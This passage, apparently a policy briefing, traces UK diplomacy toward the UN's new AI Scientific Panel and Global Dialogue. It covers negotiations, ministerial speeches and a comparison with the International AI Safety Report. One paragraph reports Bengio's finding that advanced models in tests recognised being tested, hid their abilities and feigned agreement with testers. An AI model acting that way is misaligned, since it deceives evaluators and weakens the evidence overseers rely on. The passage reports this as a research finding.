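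He did not mention the Advisory Body or its recommendations either. His closing appeal to "seize the opportunities and grasp the challenges" of AI "decisively and optimistically" repeated Cleverly's from July 2023 almost word for word. Some of the change may also come from the setting, since Kariuki was a career diplomat speaking about peace and security, while Dowden was a politician promoting a summit. The emphasis on digital divides predated December. The UK's ambassador in Geneva, Simon Manley (2024), had made the same point in *Presidential discussion on new technologies, AI and the digital divide* shortly before the Compact was adopted.

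Labour's later statements moved back towards Dowden's tone. In September 2025 David Lammy, by then deputy prime minister, told the Security Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon" (*We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*). He presented the AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report as the UK's means of making AI safe. Lloyd gave a similar account in a written answer in March 2026 (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). She first described the summits Britain had started and the Safety Report, then added that the UK was also "shaping the global conversation on AI" at the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20.

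## What has the UK done in the UN's new AI bodies?

The UK did not object when the General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. A British minister spoke at the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and called the UN's role "indispensable". In 2024, British diplomats had only "noted" the plans. But in September 2026, a new prime minister offered to lead work on global AI standards and chose the G20, the group of large economies, as the place to agree them.

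### How states designed the two bodies

The Compact left the details of both bodies to later talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led. According to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, states first met on 17 January 2025, received a zero draft on 19 March and had reached a fourth revision by 17 July.

The hardest argument was over how much say governments should have in the panel. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a bigger role in nominating experts. He says the richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke does not say what individual countries argued, so the UK's part in the dispute can only be inferred.

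In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), GPD, a group that works on human rights in digital policy, welcomed the first revision's plan for an independent committee to help oversee the choice of experts. It was worried by the second revision, which made the process more state-centred and cut the role of companies, academics and civil society in the Dialogue to a single plenary segment. The G77 and China still would not support the draft, because they wanted more help for developing countries in writing their own AI policies and laws.

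The last changes came between the third revision, in June, and the text that the UN General Assembly adopted on 26 August.

| Subject | Third revision | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated outcome | A resolution on AI governance, to be adopted before the review of the Compact in 2027 | "Common understandings on priority areas", as an input to that review |
| Limit on experts from one place | No more than two of the same nationality | No more than two of the same nationality or affiliation |
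| Nominations | Due consideration for those from states and from others | Due consideration for those from states |
| Military AI | Outside the resolution | Outside the resolution and the work of both bodies |

The most important change was to the negotiated outcome. A resolution on AI governance would have given the UN its own text on how states should govern AI, and states would have had to negotiate every line. "Common understandings" could be much looser. The change suited any government that doubted the UN's role in making rules, as the UK had in 2024, but the drafts do not show which states asked for it.

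The adopted design is modest. The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts for the panel after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years in a personal capacity. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep disclosing them. The panel writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year summarising existing research, and can add shorter briefs on particular themes. The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside existing UN meetings. Its two Co-Chairs write a summary, which states do not negotiate. UN staff support both bodies, funded by existing budgets and voluntary donations.

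No state called for a vote on the AI resolution, although the United States forced one on another text at the same sitting. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarises speeches on the resolution by Iraq, for the G77 and China, and by Denmark, for the EU, but does not mention a British one. Baroness Lloyd's later claim that the UK "shaped the passage" of the two bodies is hard to check because neither this summary nor the drafts identify a British proposal.

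A month later David Lammy spoke about AI twice at the UN. At the Security Council, he welcomed the Secretary-General's report on military AI as a chance to build "new safeguards and guardrails". Military AI is outside the remit of both new bodies, and he mentioned neither, although the Assembly had scheduled the Dialogue's launch for the same week. UNifeed's *UNGA80 / UNITED KINGDOM* (2025) quotes him as saying more generally, in the General Assembly on 25 September, that only cooperation could set AI on the right course.

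### The Scientific Panel's first report

The consensus of August 2025 ended when the General Assembly voted on the panel and the United States and Paraguay alone opposed it. The UK voted in favour, abstained or did not vote, but the totals alone do not show which.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026. According to the panel's website, they first met in person in Madrid in April. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, lead the panel. Bengio has a link to the UK through his work on the International AI Safety Report.

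The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covers seven areas:

- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
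- governance and reliability

In all seven, governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

Panel members presented their findings in Geneva on 6 July. The United Nations' record, *Setting the Scene*, is a machine-made transcript with many misheard names, so its exact wording may be unreliable. Bengio said there was still no technical guarantee that AI systems would follow human instructions, norms or laws, and no sign that progress was slowing. In tests, advanced models had recognised that they were being tested, hidden what they could do and pretended to agree with the tester. This makes a model's good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

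Ressa gave the example of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, which had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. She said an AI model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that the same skill could be used to repair such flaws or exploit them. She also cited a 14-year-old boy who had died after months of conversation with a chatbot that never told him to seek help. Among the benefits she described was a programme in India that had screened more than 600,000 people for a blinding disease and could refer them for treatment.

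The working group on governance reported that methods for measuring AI were not keeping up with the technology and that evidence from developing countries was scarce. The lack of evidence is a problem for the panel because its main advantage is meant to be its global reach.

Ressa said that all 40 experts had agreed on the findings, which she described as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", so the findings are probably cautious. Some of the co-chairs' remarks went further than the agreed text. Bengio called the current path "seriously dangerous", but said that this was his own opinion.

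### What the UK said in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. Guterres opened it by asking for common safety standards for the most advanced systems, human decisions in matters such as justice and policing, money for developing countries through a Global Fund for AI, and disclosure of the environmental impact of data centres.

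Seema Malhotra, minister for the Indo-Pacific and for equalities, spoke for the UK on the second afternoon. Individual countries had three minutes each. The transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows that she spent about half her speech on British aid. She said the UK's AI for Development programme was supporting 13 AI labs and helping to build tools in more than 40 African languages. It had also backed a maternal health service in Kenya that had reached millions of mothers.

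Malhotra then suggested three tasks for the UN. The Scientific Panel could help all countries reach a shared understanding of what AI can do and its risks. The UN could also maintain the existing principles for trustworthy AI, connect them and help countries put them into practice. Finally, it could help countries get the support and expertise they need to benefit from AI. She said the UN's "unique strength" was its ability to bring countries together and make sure every voice was heard.

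This was the UK's clearest endorsement of the panel, which in April 2024 it had wanted to discuss further before anyone created it. But Malhotra asked the UN to work with existing principles and did not call for new ones. She also did not mention the Global Fund, which Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported that afternoon. Nor did she mention the AI Security Institute, the International AI Safety Report or the summits, which British ministers usually put first when describing the UK's international work on AI. She may have been fitting a short speech to the session's theme of sharing the benefits of AI.

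Other Western governments took similar positions, with some differences of emphasis. Roberto Viola, for the EU, attached "particular importance" to the panel's work. Germany announced that it would set up its own AI safety and security institute, much as the UK had done in 2023. The United States took part despite having voted against the panel, but its representative mentioned neither the panel nor the UN. She said that only voluntary cooperation between government and industry was agile enough for AI security. China repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

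### Does the panel duplicate the International AI Safety Report?

In 2024 the UK worried that new UN bodies would repeat work already being done elsewhere. The obvious way to check is to compare the UN's work with the International AI Safety Report, since the UK follows the report closely and Bengio leads both projects.

| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A General Assembly resolution | A British commission that followed the Bletchley summit |
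| People | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints for three years | A writing team under Bengio, with advisers nominated by governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI | General-purpose AI, and in the 2026 edition mainly the risks at its frontier |
| Schedule | One report a year for the Dialogue, plus shorter briefs | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
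| Recommends policies? | No | No |
| Support staff | UN bodies | The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, in Montreal |

One argument that the panel and the Safety Report complement each other is that they differ in scope. A health ministry that wants to know whether AI can screen patients safely in a local language will get more from the panel, while an official deciding how to test a new model for dangerous abilities needs the detail of the Safety Report. The narrower scope of the report's 2026 edition made this difference clearer. The panel also has a standing that the UK could not give the Safety Report by commissioning it. The panel presents its work each year to a meeting open to every UN member, including the many African countries that had no say in nominating the Safety Report's advisers.

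On the other hand, both projects summarise existing research for governments. The findings Bengio presented first in Geneva, on deceptive models, unreliable tests and cyber security, are also central to the Safety Report. Two reviews of this material came out within five months of each other in 2026. They draw on the same small group of specialists, and a small foreign ministry may have nobody free to read both.

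The overlap is therefore mostly in the panel's work on AI science and security, with much less in agriculture, languages or child safety. Bengio's double role should help the two teams avoid repeating work. But it also means that if both reports reach the same conclusion about a risk from frontier AI, governments should be slow to treat this as independent confirmation. The panel's need for agreement among 40 people gives some protection against one person's views dominating.

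### How independent is the panel?

Oweke's main criticism concerns technology companies. Four of the 40 experts work primarily for large American technology firms, and industry pays for much of the research that the panel has to assess. The resolution requires these members to declare their interests but does not bar them from serving. A practical argument for including them is that companies know things about their newest models that outsiders do not. But disclosure only helps if somebody decides when a member should stand aside, and states did not specify in the resolution how the panel should write its rules.

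The Council on Foreign Relations article compares the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate. Governments review the IPCC's drafts and approve its summary for policymakers, and a full cycle takes six or seven years. This gives states a stake in the result but lets them delay the text. The AI panel is faster and more independent of governments, but its reports get less review, and its thematic briefs will get even less.

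UN leaders defended the panel in Geneva, although they were not answering Oweke directly. Guterres told the Dialogue that the experts were independent of "any government, any company, any institution", but he did not address the objection that some of them work for technology firms. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, answered those who thought the UN was exceeding its mandate, including the United States, by citing the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on international economic, social and humanitarian problems.

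The Safety Report could instead be criticised for government influence, because one government, the UK's, commissioned it and houses part of its staff. The UK is well placed to notice company influence on the UN panel, but if it raised the issue, it would have to expect questions about its own influence on the report.

### Could the UK link the middle powers?

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) sees an opening for the UK. It argues that the UN cannot bind the United States or China, but can help other countries make their AI rules work together. A proposal from the Geneva meeting, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", would do this by connecting existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested aiming for a minimum level of compatibility by 2027. This could mean shared terms, comparable categories of risk and a common way to report incidents.

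Chatham House thinks the UK could rally middle powers behind such work. The UK has strong research on AI safety, belongs to the US-led group Pax Silica, talks to both Washington and Beijing, and has ties to poorer countries through the Commonwealth. These are good reasons to think other countries would listen, but they do not show that the UK wants to lead them. Some of the work is also close to the common definitions and standards that the UK doubted in 2024. Malhotra's wish to connect existing principles fits Chatham House's idea better than those doubts do, but she did not offer to lead a coalition.

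The UK has also been slow to take on obligations of its own. In a House of Lords debate on 23 June 2026, Lord Clement-Jones asked when the government would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the UK had signed nearly two years earlier. Lloyd gave no date, but said the convention was flexible and would let the UK keep regulating AI sector by sector.

### The G20 and the next Dialogue

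Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, two weeks after the Geneva meeting. In his first speech to the General Assembly, on 22 September, he said that decisions about AI were "too important to be left to chance" and belonged with elected governments. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he promised to make AI central to the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, aiming to agree a single set of global principles and standards. He also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure.

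According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report on the speech, Burnham offered the UK as an "honest broker" and listed its connections, from the Security Council and the Commonwealth to China, India and Brazil. His plan is close to Chatham House's argument, but uses the G20 as the venue. It is more ambitious than anything the UK had asked of the UN. US opposition is an obvious obstacle because the G20 works by consensus. Hours before Burnham spoke, Donald Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. Norway and Finland had launched their own initiative for international control of AI the day before, and more than 20 countries had joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland.

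The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, possibly on the 3rd and 4th. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies will take over coordinating it from the UN agencies for telecoms and culture. Guterres will have left by then. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says he is leaving at a critical time for AI governance. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but Chatham House warns that a new Secretary-General could give it less priority.

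Governments will have more to do at the New York meeting than they did in Geneva. Its Co-Chairs must hold talks among states to agree the "common understandings" that replaced the proposed resolution. These will inform the review of the Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, states can decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The UK will have to take a position on both bodies in the same year that it seeks agreement on AI standards in the G20.
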